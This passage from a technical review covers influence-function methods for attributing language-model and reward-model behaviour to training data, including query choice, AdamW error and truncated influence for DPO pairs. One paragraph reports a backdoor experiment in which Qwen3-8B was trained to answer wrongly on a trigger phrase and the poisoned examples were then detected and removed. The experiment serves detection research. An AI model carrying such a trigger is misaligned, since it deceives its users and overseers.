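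Retraining after pruning tests a decision that people want to make, but it measures the joint effect of removing a group, so individual scores can be badly wrong without affecting the result. The gain can also be too small to measure, as in the reward-model experiment by Fein and Aranguiz-Dias.

### DataInf on larger language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested DataInf, LiSSA and gradient similarity on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA adapters. In one test, they fine-tuned the models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the training example with the strongest influence on a harmful answer was itself harmful.

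When half of the examples were harmful, DataInf was right 92.5% of the time for both Llama and Mistral. When only 8% were harmful, it was right 7.3% of the time for Llama and 10.0% for Mistral, about as often as guessing would be. Simply comparing the models' internal states gave the right answer at least 96% of the time.

They also repeated Kwon and colleagues' tests with arithmetic word problems and sentence transformations, with very different results. On the word problems, DataInf lost its large advantage over gradient similarity, and both reached 85% with Llama. On the sentence transformations, gradient similarity reached 13%, compared with 98.5% in the original tests, and DataInf reached 24%. Kwon and colleagues used a larger Llama model, but such reversals suggest that the outcome depends heavily on details of the fine-tuning or the implementation.

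Li and colleagues argue that the curvature correction does little because a LoRA model's Hessian has a low rank compared with the number of weights, which makes the damped inverse almost a multiple of the identity matrix. Low rank alone is not enough, because the training gradients lie in the directions where the Gauss-Newton matrix has curvature, and the correction disappears there only if the damping is much larger than the curvature. DataInf more likely resembles gradient similarity because it can correct strongly for only one direction per layer.

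### Correct and incorrect sentences

Tests like these rely on the assumption that the examples a person considers relevant are the ones that changed the model. To check this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

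Each grammatical item was a minimal pair, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The score of a training sentence was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. This is much like using the margin of a held-out comparison as the query, since most of what the two sentences share cancels. The cancellation is not exact because each influence was a cosine, normalised separately.

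The researchers then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the construction or fact. For the largest model, the best influence method reached 86% for quantifiers after "there is" or "there are", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", where a keyword search called BM25 reached 100%. The best scores on the other two constructions were no higher than 51%, and on facts they were 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. K-FAC was the best influence method on all four constructions, and TrackStar, which corrects compressed gradients with a matrix of their average products, was the best on facts. Gradient similarity was the weakest overall.

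Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities involved and 19% mentioned both. The low percentages may therefore partly reflect how the model actually learned. The retraining can't show whether they do, because it confirmed only the combined effect of each group of sentences, with a single seed, and not the effects of individual sentences.

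For reflexive pronouns and for words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, ranking by the correct sentence alone, without contrasting it with an incorrect one, was not enough to find the relevant training data. This supports using the difference between two responses' rewards as the query for a reward model, instead of the reward of one response.

### Different questions with different right answers

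Two influence scores can disagree even if neither contains any approximation error. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three choices behind every score: the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data, and the way the model responds to that change. Some of the same researchers also tested DataInf.

One study trained a logistic regression on images of clothing, where the effects could be calculated accurately, and varied one of three choices at a time. Rankings based on one gradient step and on five were similar. The ranking based on the inverse Hessian, which describes what happens if training continues to a new minimum, had almost no correlation with the one-step ranking. Removing an example also produced a different ranking from giving it more weight. With all three choices fixed, the linear approximation became less accurate as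 the change grew.

Pairwise comparisons avoid one of these ambiguities. In a ten-class task, the ranking of training examples can depend on whether influence is measured on an image's loss or on the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. With only two responses, that lead is the margin. For a single held-out pair, ranking training examples from helpful to harmful by their influence on the margin gives the same order as ranking them by their influence on the loss.

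The team then gave 20% of the images in a CIFAR-10 training set wrong labels and used 5,000 correctly labelled images as the query set. The table shows the average precision for finding the wrong labels; random ranking would score about 0.20. The target logit is the network's raw output for the correct class.

| Method | Loss as query | Target logit as query | Lead over strongest rival as query |
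|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

LiSSA looks much better than TracIn if the query is the loss, and much worse if it is the target logit, so a test with only one kind of query can be misleading about which method is better. Comparing internal states, which had worked very well for finding harmful text, scored only 0.216. This method ignores the labels, so it can find related examples but can't distinguish those that help from those that harm.

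The choice of query also affected the results of retraining. Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest raised test accuracy by 3.2 points when the query was the target logit and by 1.1 points when it was the loss. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give wrong answers when a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts. TracIn found the responsible examples with an average precision of 0.872 when the query was the logit of the answer and 0.481 when it was the loss on the whole response. TRAK's average precision never exceeded 0.2. Retraining without the top 10% of TracIn's best ranking cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to about 5%, which confirmed in this case that the detected examples had caused the behaviour.

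### Errors that build up during training

Deng and colleagues studied where the errors come from and also checked their scores by leaving one example out of a single training step. For a reward model trained for one pass, this check is practically the same as leave-one-out retraining with a fixed seed, because each comparison appears in only one step.

Once the formula modelled AdamW correctly, its accuracy depended mostly on the learning rate and the number of training steps left. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual effects.

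| Model | Higher learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network on digits | 0.205 (10⁻³) | 0.786 (10⁻⁵) |
| Convolutional network on digits | 0.090 (10⁻³) | 0.791 (10⁻⁵) |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.734 (10⁻⁴) | 0.842 (10⁻⁵) |

Large steps move the weights further from the point where the linear approximation is accurate, and the error accumulates with every later step. In the small networks, the ranking of examples within the last few steps was almost perfect at every learning rate. For a reward model trained for one pass, scores should therefore be more reliable for comparisons near the end of the data than for those at the beginning.

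Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. In the small networks, the rank correlation between the estimated and true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. If this holds for reward models, the method could identify the comparisons whose scores are least reliable.

They attribute the error that remains after modelling AdamW mainly to the linear approximation. Some of it may come from the curvature matrix. The method they started from replaces each step's Hessian with the empirical Fisher, the average outer product of the batch's loss gradients, and their AdamW version extends that calculation.

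Even when the estimates modelled AdamW, the correlations for Llama-3.2-1B were far below the LDS of 0.97 that metagradients reached for Gemma-2B. The measures differ, since a rank correlation over single examples gives the many tiny effects as much weight as the few large ones. Ilyas and Engstrom had also made their training procedure smoother first.

### Truncated influence on preference pairs

Zhang and colleagues' work on DPO is one of the few studies of pairwise losses that retrained on pairs grouped by score. They ranked the pairs by gradient similarity to a validation set and trained on each third separately. Training on the middle third worked better than training on the lowest or highest. The pattern was similar for two small models and for scores from different checkpoints.

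The proposed truncated influence function keeps a pair only if its score lies between two thresholds. The lower threshold excludes pairs that conflict with the validation set, and the upper one guards against overfitting to that set's imperfect labels.

Truncation is a rule for choosing training data, and it doesn't make the scores more accurate. The highest-scoring pairs may be the most helpful ones to add individually, even if training only on them overshoots. Removing just these pairs from the full dataset would be a better test of the scores. If the validation labels have inflated their scores, the model should improve without them.

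For large models, Zhang and colleagues replace the gradients with two proxies. One is how much a pair's loss falls when a copy of the model is trained on the validation pairs, and the other is the pair's current margin. For Llama-3.2-1B, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.66 with gradient similarity.

This positive correlation can arise even though a large margin means a small error and a small gradient. A DPO margin is zero before training, and afterwards it is roughly proportional to the dot product of Δg with the total change in the weights. If training has moved the weights in a direction that also improves results on the validation set, pairs with positive margins will tend to be helpful. A reward model with a random initial head doesn't start with margins of zero, so the equivalent proxy would be the change in the margin since the start of training.

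The margin can't reveal a bias that the model learns from the training data as a whole. If most comparisons favour long answers and the query set favours concise ones, the pairs won by longer responses will have large margins and look helpful. The fall in loss avoids this problem because it depends on the query set.

The final rule keeps pairs in the middle range of both proxies. Zhang and colleagues compared its selection with that of truncated influence, measuring overlap as the number of pairs in both selections divided by the size of the smaller one. The overlap was 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for either proxy alone. These figures make the agreement look stronger than it is, because two unrelated selections that each kept 64% of the data would overlap by 0.64.

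Training on the 64% of UltraFeedback pairs that the rule selected raised Llama-3.1-8B's average win rate against the model before DPO from 77.8% to 86.6% on four benchmarks, as judged by a language model. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the win rate rose from 61.8% to 68.7%. Random selections of the same size gave 75.0% for Llama and 61.6% for Qwen.

Zhang and colleagues also selected pairs by truncated influence itself for Pythia-410M, which is small enough that they could compute the gradients. The win rate on UltraFeedback was 85.4%, compared with 86.1% for the proxies and 75.3% for the full dataset. The proxies only partly reproduced the influence scores but selected equally good training data, so the improvement over the full dataset is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. The scores that Zhang and colleagues call exact also leave out the inverse Hessian, so the experiment can't show how much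 accuracy a curvature correction would add.
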